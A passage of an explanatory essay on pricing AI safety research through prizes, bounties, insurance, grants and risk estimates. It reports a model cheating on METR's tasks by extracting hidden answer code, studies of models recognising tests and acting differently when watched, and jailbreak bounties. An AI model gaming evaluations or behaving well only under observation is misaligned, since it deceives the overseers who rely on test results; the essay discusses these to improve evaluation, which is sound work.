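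The fund offered $500,000 for any analysis that moved its 15% forecast down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It also offered $500,000 for moving its 2043 forecast to 10% or 45%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. It promised smaller prizes for the most useful entries even if its forecasts didn't change.

Unusually, the fund explained how the result would be worth money to it. Beckstead and colleagues expected better answers to change how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. If an essay led them to move $300 million to projects that did 10% more good per dollar, it would be worth $30 million to them, twenty times the top prize. They published no such calculation, and they also wanted a bold test of prizes as a way to give money away. Still, a funder can estimate the value of better information about its own spending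 far more easily than the value of avoiding a catastrophe.

Verification was difficult because entrants had to change the minds of people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject, and those same people would decide whether an entry had succeeded. As a safeguard, the fund asked a panel of superforecasters to look for entries that deserved a prize and hadn't received one. But if the panel thought the fund had wrongly withheld one of the largest prizes, the fund promised only $200,000 or more. An entrant who distrusted the fund would have been wise to value the $1.5 million prize at closer to $200,000.

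FTX filed for bankruptcy less than two months after the announcement. Beckstead, who had resigned, added a note that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes and suggested that entrants try Open Philanthropy's contest instead. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes that contest as a spiritual successor to the Future Fund's, and the contest accepted work published from the day the Future Fund made its offer. Schukraft (2023) reports 135 submissions and first prizes of $50,000. An essay that could have won $1.5 million in October 2022 could therefore win only a thirtieth as much a year later, although its arguments were just as valuable.

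Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute a retroactive prize of $75,000 for its report on the 2022 tournament that produced the 0.38% extinction forecast. The prize was larger than any of the essay prizes.

### A fund that warns against reading its prices

The Corrigibility Research Fund rewards work on making AI systems corrigible, meaning that they don't resist when people correct them or shut them down. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) reports that the fund gave out $27,000 in July 2026 and another $48,000 on 30 September. About two dozen researchers shared the money. Harms, the fund's only manager, tells readers, "Don't take the specific size of each prize purse too seriously."

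The list of winners supports his warning. He passed over Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and five other leading contributors to the subject so that he could spend a small budget on less established people who were still working on it. Somebody who used his prizes as valuations would conclude that the founding work was worth nothing. He awarded the first $27,000 to six researchers, mostly to test the process, as he explains in a comment on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*.

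One researcher has received both a prize and a grant from the fund. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) sets out a way to construct goals that give an AI no incentive to avoid updates or shutdown. Harms considers the paper perhaps the clearest recent advance on the subject and gave Hudson a $14,000 prize for it. The fund also gave Hudson's new research group a $20,000 grant for future work, according to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*. Harms describes the grant as a vote of confidence that would give the group a little more time and encourage bigger funders, so its larger size does not show that he values the unfinished work more than the finished paper.

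The size of the budget explains most of these figures. In the first round of grants, more than 100 applicants asked for a total of about $2.5 million, but Harms had planned to spend $50,000 to $150,000. He gave $132,000 to eight of them and wrote that many others deserved funding. A project that received nothing in August might have received $20,000 from a fund twice the size.

The fund has promised at least $60,000 more in prizes in mid-December 2026 but has not yet paid them. Harms hopes such prizes will become regular, predictable and large enough for researchers to plan around. Until then, they are more useful for thanking researchers for past work than for learning what would attract new work.

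### Bounties for broken safeguards

AI companies also pay outsiders to find faults in their safeguards. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a set of filters meant to stop its model from helping with chemical weapons. It offered $10,000 to the first person to get answers to all eight test questions, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every question. More than 300 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of the attackers' work. Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of newer safeguards.

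A company should pay a bounty if learning about the fault is worth more to it than the payment. The report gives the company time to fix the fault before somebody misuses the model or embarrasses the company. The $25,000 is therefore at best a lower limit on the private value of finding one fault. It excludes most of the harm to the public, and it can't be scaled up to give the value of a safeguard with no such faults.

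The number of failed attempts is better evidence of a safeguard's strength than the size of the bounty. Suppose 100 skilled people, whose time is worth $150 an hour, each spend 40 hours attacking a safeguard and all fail. Each attempt costs $6,000. If the attempts were independent, we can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below 3%, so breaking the safeguard would cost a similar attacker more than $200,000 on average. If only two people had tried, an unclaimed bounty would be almost no evidence that the safeguard is strong.

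Those figures apply to people willing to report what they find. A method for stealing model weights could be worth far more to a foreign intelligence service than to the developer's bounty programme. Prices for phone exploits give some idea of the gap. Apple raised its top reward for a method of breaking into an iPhone to $2 million in 2025, but a year earlier a broker that sells such methods to governments was advertising up to $7 million. A bounty for weight security would need to compete with buyers like these or restrict entry to people the developer trusts.

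### Selling the credit for finished work

A retroactive prize helps only researchers who can afford to do the work first. Impact certificates are meant to solve this problem by letting investors pay for the work in exchange for any prize it later wins.

For example, a researcher needs $50,000 to test a way to detect deception. She thinks there is a 40% chance that a foundation will pay $200,000 for the result in two years, so the expected payment is $80,000. An investor who wants a 20% annual return would give her about $55,600 today for the right to that payment. She can start work immediately, and the investor bears the risk that the foundation pays nothing.

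If investors trade these rights, the prices become forecasts of what the foundation will pay. That is useful to a funder who wants early opinions from people with money at stake. But a price of $55,600 doesn't measure what the result is worth to society, because an investor who expects the foundation to overlook good work will pay very little for the rights to it.

Trials have been small. In 2015, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace bought shares in the impact of finished projects. In 2023, the funding platform Manifund let investors buy shares in forecasting projects, and the blogger Scott Alexander promised to reward the best of them later. Neither trial was large enough to show whether investors can pick valuable research. The money a project has raised may also sway the judges, as Austin noticed with his own valuations. If this happens regularly, a high early price can contribute to a high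 payment later.

A more serious objection is that paying for good outcomes can encourage projects that do more harm than good on average. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of producing $1 million of benefit and a 50% chance of causing $3 million of damage. On average it does $1 million of net damage. But the foundation will pay $1 million if the project succeeds and nothing if it does damage, so the right to the payment is worth $500,000 to an investor who ignores the delay. Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt made this argument in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*. It matters for AI safety because some results, such as a new way to attack models, could help attackers or defenders when published. The foundation could promise to pay according to how good the project looked at the start, but it would then lose much of the advantage of judging in hindsight.

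The largest trial of retroactive funding took place outside AI safety. In early 2024 Optimism, a blockchain network, divided 30 million of its own tokens, then worth roughly $100 million, among 501 projects. Members voted on what each project had contributed to the network. There were too many projects for most voters to assess properly, and in the next round they voted instead on which measures of usage should count. That made judging easier, but usage is a poor measure of a safety result whose benefit is to prevent something from happening.

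### What an insurance premium could reveal

If a developer buys insurance against theft of its model weights, the insurer has to estimate how likely a theft is. A safety measure that makes theft less likely should therefore lower the premium, and the size of the discount is some evidence of the measure's effect.

Let $q$ be the yearly chance of a claim, $L$ the payment if there is one, and $\lambda$ the extra share that the insurer charges for its costs and profit. Then

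$$\text{premium} = (1+\lambda)\,q\,L$$

Suppose the policy pays $200 million for a theft and the insurer charges the expected payout plus 25%. If the security measure cuts the chance of a theft from 4% a year to 2%, the annual premium falls from $10 million to $5 million. The developer should then be willing to pay up to $5 million a year for the measure for the savings on the premium alone.

The discount greatly understates the social value. If a theft would do $20 billion of harm on average, halving the chance of one is worth $400 million a year, eighty times the discount. However, a funder who knows $L$ and $\lambda$ can calculate from the discount that the chance of theft falls by two percentage points, then multiply that by its own estimate of the harm. The insurer thus provides an estimate of the fall in risk, which surveys of the public can't.

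Limited liability explains part of the gap. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a start-up with $50 million in assets gains little from a policy that pays $20 billion. The developer also may not be liable for much of what a thief does with its model, in which case the premium wouldn't reflect that harm. A law could require more cover, as the United States does for nuclear power, but even there the industry's combined cover is only about $16 billion per accident.

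Insurers lack data even for the losses they do cover. They usually set premiums from past claims, and AI has produced few that would help with a rare disaster. If ten developers went five years without an insured theft, the data would still be consistent with a yearly chance of nearly 6% per developer, so an insurer couldn't use it to tell a 2% chance from a 4% one. Developers also release new models every few months, so old claims may be a poor guide to current risk. An insurer could use attack tests and expert judgement instead, but its premium would then be an expert estimate backed by the insurer's money. Having money at stake gives the insurer a strong reason to be accurate about common claims but a much weaker one for rare claims, because an insurer that charges too little for a once-in-a-century loss can make a profit for decades before it finds out.

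In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. If a policy excludes these claims, it has no premium from which to infer the value of a safeguard. For protecting model weights, the most useful quotes would come from specialist cyber insurers, who already cover data theft and could inspect the security measure before setting a price.

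### Grants many times larger than the prizes

Funders spend far more on safety through grants than through prizes. The Alignment Project, an international programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), began in July 2025 with over £15 million and now has £27 million. OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million of that, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first 60 projects are in eight countries. Projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million each, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

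If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, the average would be £450,000. They may have received less, because the government's February 2026 announcement mentioned a second round that summer. UK AISI's programme page, *The Alignment Project*, now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

Single organisations have received more than that. Resolution, which plans to automate much of alignment research, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its only initial funder (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the same foundation granted $36 million to the non-profit Redwood Research, which is about as much as the entire Alignment Project at current exchange rates.

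Other programmes are closer to the prizes in the amount per recipient. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 organisations that shared more than $5 million, an average of roughly $455,000. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's own model-training service. Such credits can cost the company much less than their face value if it has spare computing power.

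A grant is paid whether or not the work succeeds, but a funder can still use it to calculate a minimum value for success. If a grant of $G$ has a chance $p$ of producing the result, and nothing else useful comes of it, the result must be worth at least $G/p$ to justify the grant. For Resolution, success would have to be worth at least $1.6 billion if the chance of success were 10%, and at least $16 billion if it were 1%. Coefficient Giving has not published a probability. It may also expect useful partial results, which would lower both figures.

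Linch Zhang has suggested a price of $1 million to $10 million for each one-in-a-million cut in existential risk. The $160 million grant is therefore worth making if it lowers the risk by at least 16 in a million at the higher price, or 160 in a million at the lower one. That seems possible for an organisation that might change how the whole field works, but the size of the grant is not evidence that it will.

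The supply of money affects all these prices. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, says that the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give away $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Stan describes further funding of up to $40 billion a year, which depends on two AI companies going public. If the listings succeed, funders could soon pay several times as much for the same research. A funder who bases an award on 2026 grants would then offer too little to compete for researchers, even though the result's social value had not changed.

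### Proposals for a billion dollars

Several people have proposed prizes larger than all of these grants put together. In 2022, Rethink Priorities published a rapid study of a very large alignment prize, which took its author about 16 hours. The study estimated with 70% confidence that the total cost would be between $10 million and $2 billion. The upper end came from a $1 billion prize that Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, had discussed mainly as a placeholder to show that a lot of money could be spent on prizes.

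The study valued the prize by the research hours it would attract, using the Millennium Prizes as a comparison. These offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems. Another group had estimated a million hours of work for one problem, which implies 7 million hours for all seven, or one dollar of prize money per hour. The author guessed that an alignment prize would attract a fortieth as many hours, or 175,000, about 5% of all the time that people had spent on AI safety up to then. A $1 billion prize would then cost $5,700 an hour. If it attracted ten times as many hours, each would cost $570, still nearly four times what Chen and colleagues paid.

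The comparison suggests that mathematicians don't work on these problems for the cash, so a large prize may be a very expensive way to buy their time. The author expected a $100 million prize to attract nearly as many submissions as a $1 billion prize. That is plausible for academics, but not for companies if each attempt costs $10 million and has a 1% chance of success, because even a single team would need a $1 billion prize to break even.

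Neither sum would help without a target that people could verify. According to the study, the main obstacle was the lack of a suitable question. OscarD suggests an award of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", payable only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with high certainty that somebody had done it. He thinks one big prize at the end is probably not the best approach, because progress is likely to come in many small steps. The panel would also have to judge whether a method will work on systems that may not exist yet, so a team could solve the problem and wait years for the panel to agree.

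One proposal published with OscarD's essay would award prizes in hindsight. Ten successive annual juries would judge each of ten years, and each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in the year being judged. The hundred awards would total $1 billion. A project that looked good at first but later turned out to be useless would win only the early awards.

The delay makes those awards less attractive than they look. Someone who won all ten awards for one year's work would receive $100 million over the following decade. At the end of that year, this is worth $67 million at an 8% discount rate and $42 million at 20%. OscarD argues that paying later can benefit the funder, who might more than double the money in the meantime. But a reader pointed out that this works only if the funder earns a higher return than the researchers could. If both can double their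 money in a year, a researcher will value £1 million today as much as £2 million next year.

OscarD thinks the most promising area for a prize is hardware for verifying how AI developers use their computing power. The AI Futures Project, for example, has argued for a device that would let a data centre run AI models but not train them. A funder could commit to buying a stated number of these devices. It would still need to estimate what slowing or monitoring AI development is worth, but it could get manufacturers' quotes for the cost of each device, whereas the cost of "solving alignment" is much harder to estimate. The same approach would suit a measure for protecting model weights that consists mainly of hardware.

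## From a test result to a reduction in risk

A security device's price and a panel's confirmation that it passed its test don't show how much safer the device makes the world. If a safeguard blocks 95% of attacks in an agreed test, the funder has a verified result, but not a measure of the reduction in catastrophes it wanted. To estimate that reduction, the funder still needs values for the other factors in the five-factor chain.

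### Tests that reward capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that many safety benchmarks mostly measured general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

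| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |

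For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 68% with one another. A prize for a high TruthfulQA score would therefore probably have gone to whoever had the largest model, and companies were building larger models anyway. A prize for less sycophancy would have paid for something that scaling up didn't provide. But as Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have a low correlation too.

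Those models are now old, but later work has found similar problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests with the same label rank models similarly. Tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often didn't. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests with the same label, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

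One question in a widely used bias test says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on this test was more closely related to reasoning scores than to scores on other bias tests. It is often the only bias test whose results companies report for a new model.

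When tests with the same label agree only weakly, a funder can't choose between them by label. Each may still be useful, since "bias" may cover several unrelated faults. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Among 18 models, the small model Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on a test of whether agents complete harmful tasks, but last at recognising harmless records as harmless. The harmful-task score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails, so an incompetent agent can score as safe.

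Scoring rules can also reward a model that makes no judgement at all. In one test that Wang and colleagues examined, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on the headline measure, which gives no direct credit for labelling harmless records as safe. That score is higher than those of five of the 21 models tested. A prize for refusing dangerous requests has the same weakness, because a model that refuses everything would win it. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on tests of needless refusal, so a funder should set targets for both kinds of test.

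Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, goes further, arguing that no agreed criterion separates safety research from capability research. In interpretability, for instance, nobody knows how to tell whether a result will do more to detect jailbreaks or to construct them. Kapelko would fund only projects with a low correlation with capability, measured as Ren and colleagues proposed. But that correlation describes how a benchmark ranks many models, and it doesn't show how much of a project's effect goes into capability.

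A more direct check is to apply the new method to several existing models and compare each model's safety and capability scores before and after. If safety improves while capability stays the same, the improvement isn't just a by-product of a more capable model. This check works well for a training method or a filter, but less well for an idea that might help people build both safer and more capable models years later.

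### Scores that depend on the scoring rule

Even a test of the right thing can produce very different results depending on the scoring method. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. If a model's horizon is one hour, it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

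| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and there weren't many long tasks to begin with. METR (2026) counted 228 tasks in the current set, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more.

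Suppose a funder had promised to pay for a safeguard that works on a model with a time horizon of at least 24 hours. If a safeguard worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, the funder would pay nothing under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, but the full award under either of the other two rules. The funder needs to choose the rule before anyone knows who will benefit from it.

A contestant for a large award should also have no power to approve or block the evaluator's report. OpenAI had that power over METR's post, which it had to review and approve before publication. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them and that the public shouldn't treat the exercise as formal oversight.

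Chance causes errors too, and researchers often ignore it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review which found that only 16% of 445 articles about benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is a particular problem for prizes, because lucky entries are more likely to win. Suppose a safeguard passes if it fails in fewer than 5 of 100 trials. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 8% has about a 9% chance of passing. If twenty teams each enter one that bad, there is an 85% chance that at least one will pass. Testing the apparent winner again on fresh trials removes most of this problem cheaply.

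### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, assembled 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which came from tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would pick out the test about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

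That study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or behave differently as a result. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so this figure is a lower limit on how often it recognised the test.

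Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews an experiment in which adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. A later experiment on models with published weights found at most small effects on their answers. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

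Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and behaves perfectly in the tests it recognises. The test will show misbehaviour in 0.8% of tasks. If a team then trains the model and the only effect is to raise recognition to 90%, the measured rate falls to 0.4%. An award based on that rate would credit the team with halving the problem, though users would be no safer. *The Evaluation Differential* raises this possibility about OpenAI's training against scheming, which reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation.

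METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less visible misbehaviour, METR might worry more that the model had learned to avoid detection. A funder therefore can't assume that a better score means a lower risk.

Li and colleagues built their tool to measure how easily models recognise a given test, so a funder could use it to choose tests that look like ordinary work. The funder could also compare test scores with records of real use. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to suppress its recognition of tests and see whether its behaviour gets worse. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that ends in a narrower claim about safety instead of a capability score. For example, a developer might claim only that the model behaves well in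 settings that resemble the test. A funder could then reduce $\Delta p$, the fall in risk, to cover only those settings.

The weight-security example largely avoids this problem, because a limit on outgoing data works the same way whether or not it is being tested. The developer's staff might work harder during a test, though, if they know when the attack will come.

### From blocked attacks to fewer catastrophes

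Engineers in other industries often can't wait for accidents to show whether a system is safe, so they write a safety case. A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how the practice began in Britain and spread to fields such as healthcare, self-driving vehicles and high-rise buildings.

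A quantified safety case puts a probability on its main claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a company called RobotCorp wants to use an AI coding agent. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The example sets out the controls and evidence RobotCorp would need to make that case, but doesn't show that the claim is true.

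Testing alone could hardly establish a claim like this. To be 95% confident that the chance of unacceptable harm in three months is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 independent three-month trials without such harm, or roughly 7,500 years of use. Running thousands of copies at once would be faster, but the copies would share any fault, so the trials wouldn't be independent.

Engineers can instead estimate the probability of a disaster with a fault tree. They start with the disaster and work backwards through the events that could cause it. If any one of several rare events would be enough, they add the probabilities. If several events must happen together, they multiply their probabilities, using the probability of each event given the ones already counted.

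Suppose there is a 4% chance a year that someone steals a frontier model's weights. Outsiders breaking in over the network account for 2.5 percentage points of that, dishonest employees for 1 point and compromised suppliers for 0.5 points. In an attack test, a new measure stops 80% of network break-ins. That removes 2 points, halving the chance of theft. If 1 theft in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe, the yearly risk falls by 20 in a million. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the risk falls by 200 in a million, and if it is 1 in 10,000, by 2 in a million. Only the 80% comes from the attack test, and the funder has to estimate the other inputs.

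Fault trees are most misleading when failures share a cause. If a thief has to defeat two locks and each fails 1% of the time, the chance that both fail appears to be 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of each lock's failures come from a flaw that defeats both, the chance is about 1 in 900. A fault tree also leaves out any route that nobody thought of. It is still useful because critics can see each assumption and dispute it.

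Where there are no records, the funder can ask experts to estimate the risk with and without a safeguard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their model weights private and guarded against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

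The safeguards together lower the estimate by 0.85 percentage points. With at least 100,000 deaths per epidemic, this avoids at least 850 expected deaths, worth at least $8.5 billion at $10 million a life. The full value applies only if AI gives non-experts that ability, so a funder who thinks there is a 50% chance of this would halve it. The 0.85-point reduction is the difference between two group medians, which can differ from the reduction a typical expert expects.

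*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, comes closer to converting a test score into a risk. It describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median forecast probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

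On those numbers, a safeguard that cut the AI group's success rate from 25% back to 5% would lower the yearly risk by 0.4 percentage points. The survey defined a major outbreak as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. If each life is valued at $10 million, 100,000 deaths are also a $1 trillion loss, so by either threshold the safeguard would be worth at least $4 billion for that year.

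This figure probably overstates what such a safeguard would achieve. Forecasters would take a 25% success rate as a sign that AI had become more capable overall, including at steps the trial didn't cover. Stopping a model from helping with the three tasks wouldn't remove those other capabilities. The forecasters had also been badly wrong about the original trial, for which their median prediction was 27% success with AI. Their starting estimates of outbreak risk varied widely too, with a quarter of them at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

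People may agree more about the proportion of a risk that a safeguard removes than about the risk itself. In Gan's illustrative scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%. The drops are 24 and 11 percentage points, but the underlying hazard falls by just under half in both cases. A funder could ask experts for the proportional cut and apply it to several starting levels of risk.

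### Whether developers use it, and for how long

One developer's use of a safety measure protects only some of the people at risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer as saying that a rival might release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, which could limit how much the developer's own safeguards reduce the risk. If that happened, the developer would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, but this promise would still allow it to weaken them. An inspector who finds a measure in use today therefore can't be sure that it will stay in use under competition.

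Suppose five developers are equally likely to have their model weights stolen, and the measure halves the chance of theft wherever it is installed. If all five use it, thefts fall by 50%. If only three use it, thefts fall by 30%, or by 15% if half of the thieves it stops steal from the other two developers instead. In that last case, the measure cuts yearly risk by 6 in a million, compared with 20 in a million if all five use it. The funder therefore has to estimate how many thieves would switch targets.

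How long the measure lasts depends on how quickly the models and the attackers improve. Experts can greatly underestimate this speed. In the biosecurity study, most participants thought that AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and a partner organisation found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A funder who relied on the experts' dates would have overestimated by years how long a safeguard designed for weaker models would last.

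Testing a safeguard on larger models gives some early warning. For example, AI agents developed training methods for Chen and colleagues that kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. To use such evidence to predict how long a safeguard will last, the funder can estimate the chance that each new generation of models makes it useless. If that chance is 20% and a new generation arrives every six months, the safeguard will last five generations on average, or two and a half years. If the chance is 50%, the average is one year.

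### Whether someone would have found it anyway

The funder should count only the time before somebody else would have produced the same result. Let $h$ be the yearly rate at which the result becomes obsolete and $g$ the yearly rate at which another team would have found it. If both rates are constant, the average period of extra protection is

$$T \times c = \frac{1}{h+g}$$

With an average lifetime of two and a half years, $h$ is 0.4. If another team would have taken two years on average to find the same result, $g$ is 0.5, and the result adds about 1.1 years of protection. By reducing risk by 20 in a million a year for two and a half years, the weight-security measure would have prevented 50 in a million of risk. Adjusting for partial adoption and rediscovery lowers this to less than 7 in a million.

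Cheaper research makes $g$ larger. If AI agents can solve a well-specified problem within days, somebody else would probably have solved it soon without the award, unless nobody had a reason to try. The targets that are easiest to specify in a prize may therefore have the smallest counterfactual benefit.

The gap between the winner and the runner-up doesn't measure $g$, because the runner-up may also have entered because of the award. If the second-best team was six months behind, the winner brought the result forward by six months, but the award may have brought it forward by a different amount. A funder with twenty comparable targets could estimate the effect of awards by choosing ten at random, announcing awards for those now, and leaving the other ten without awards for two years. The difference in progress between the two groups would be the effect of the awards, provided that teams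 didn't move from one group of targets to the other. A funder with one target has to rely on forecasts and on what developers were planning before the award.

### Dividing credit between results

Some safety results work only in combination. Suppose one team develops a chip that keeps model weights encrypted in memory, and another develops a way to confirm that the chip in a server is genuine. Without this check, a thief could substitute a fake chip, and the check is useless without the secure chip. Together they lower the risk by 20 in a million, a reduction worth $68 billion to Americans. The whole benefit depends on each team's work, but a funder that credits both in full counts it twice, for a total of $136 billion.

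The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides the total fairly in a particular sense. The funder imagines the results arriving in every possible order, notes how much each one adds when it arrives, and takes the average. With two results there are only two orders:

| Order of arrival | Added by the encrypted chip | Added by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip first | $0 | $68 billion |
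| Check first | $68 billion | $0 |
| Average | $34 billion | $34 billion |

The method also works when each result has some value alone. Together, the biosecurity safeguards lowered the forecast by 0.85 percentage points. Suppose experts thought that the developers' safeguards alone would lower it by 0.25 points and DNA screening alone by 0.35. The developers' safeguards would then add 0.25 points if they came first and 0.50 if they came second, so their share is the average, 0.375 points. Screening would add 0.35 or 0.60, so its share is 0.475. The shares add up to 0.85, so no part of the reduction is counted twice.

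Using Shapley shares to decide what to pay for next can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose two parts are worth $100 million together and nothing separately. The first already exists, and the second would cost $60 million. Building the second part is worthwhile because it would add $100 million in value, but a funder who refused to pay more than its $50 million Shapley share would leave it unbuilt. For a new award, the funder should ask what the result would add to what already exists or will probably exist soon.

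The shares also depend on what counts as one result. If the chip team described its work as two separate inventions, both essential, there would be three results with equal shares. The team would then receive two-thirds of the credit, about $45 billion instead of $34 billion, for the same work. The number of combinations to value also doubles with each added result, so ten results have more than a thousand. Shapley shares are therefore practical only for small groups of results that the funder has defined in advance.

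### Results that do harm as well

A safety result can make AI more capable, so that developers reach dangerous abilities sooner. Kapelko models a fund in which a share $\rho$ of the spending speeds up capability and the rest improves safety. There is a critical share,

$$\rho_{crit} = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

above which no amount of extra money lets safety catch up in time. $A$ is larger when a dollar buys more safety and when dangerous capability is further away. $B$ is larger when a dollar buys more capability and when more safety work remains. If $A$ and $B$ are equal, the critical share is 50%, and if $A$ is a quarter of $B$, it is 20%. Kapelko doesn't estimate either quantity, so the model can't say which side of the line any real programme is on. It does show that a funder can't make up for large side effects by spending more. Gan's scenario points the same way. A regulator who fixes the allocation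 of computing power before knowing how safety research works loses little, unless that research also advances capability.

A small speed-up can cancel a large safety benefit. Suppose an extra month of preparation before dangerous AI arrives would lower the risk of catastrophe by 600 in a million. A result that lowers the risk by 20 in a million then does net harm if it brings that AI forward by more than a day. But faster progress also has benefits. If avoiding a month of delay is worth $19 billion to $34 billion, as in the example based on Gan's model, and each one in a million of risk is valued at $3.4 billion, the benefit would offset 6 to 10 in a million of extra risk. A funder should count a speed-up against a result if they think a month of preparation removes more risk than that, and in its favor if they think it removes less.

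Developers may also respond to a safeguard by taking more risk. If a filter halves the harm per use and the developer then offers the model to twice as many people, total harm stays the same. Some safety frameworks make this response likely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one in which an internal group decides whether the safeguards for a planned release reduce its risk enough. With a better safeguard, the company can release a more dangerous model at the same remaining risk, which gives the public a more useful model but doesn't make people safer.

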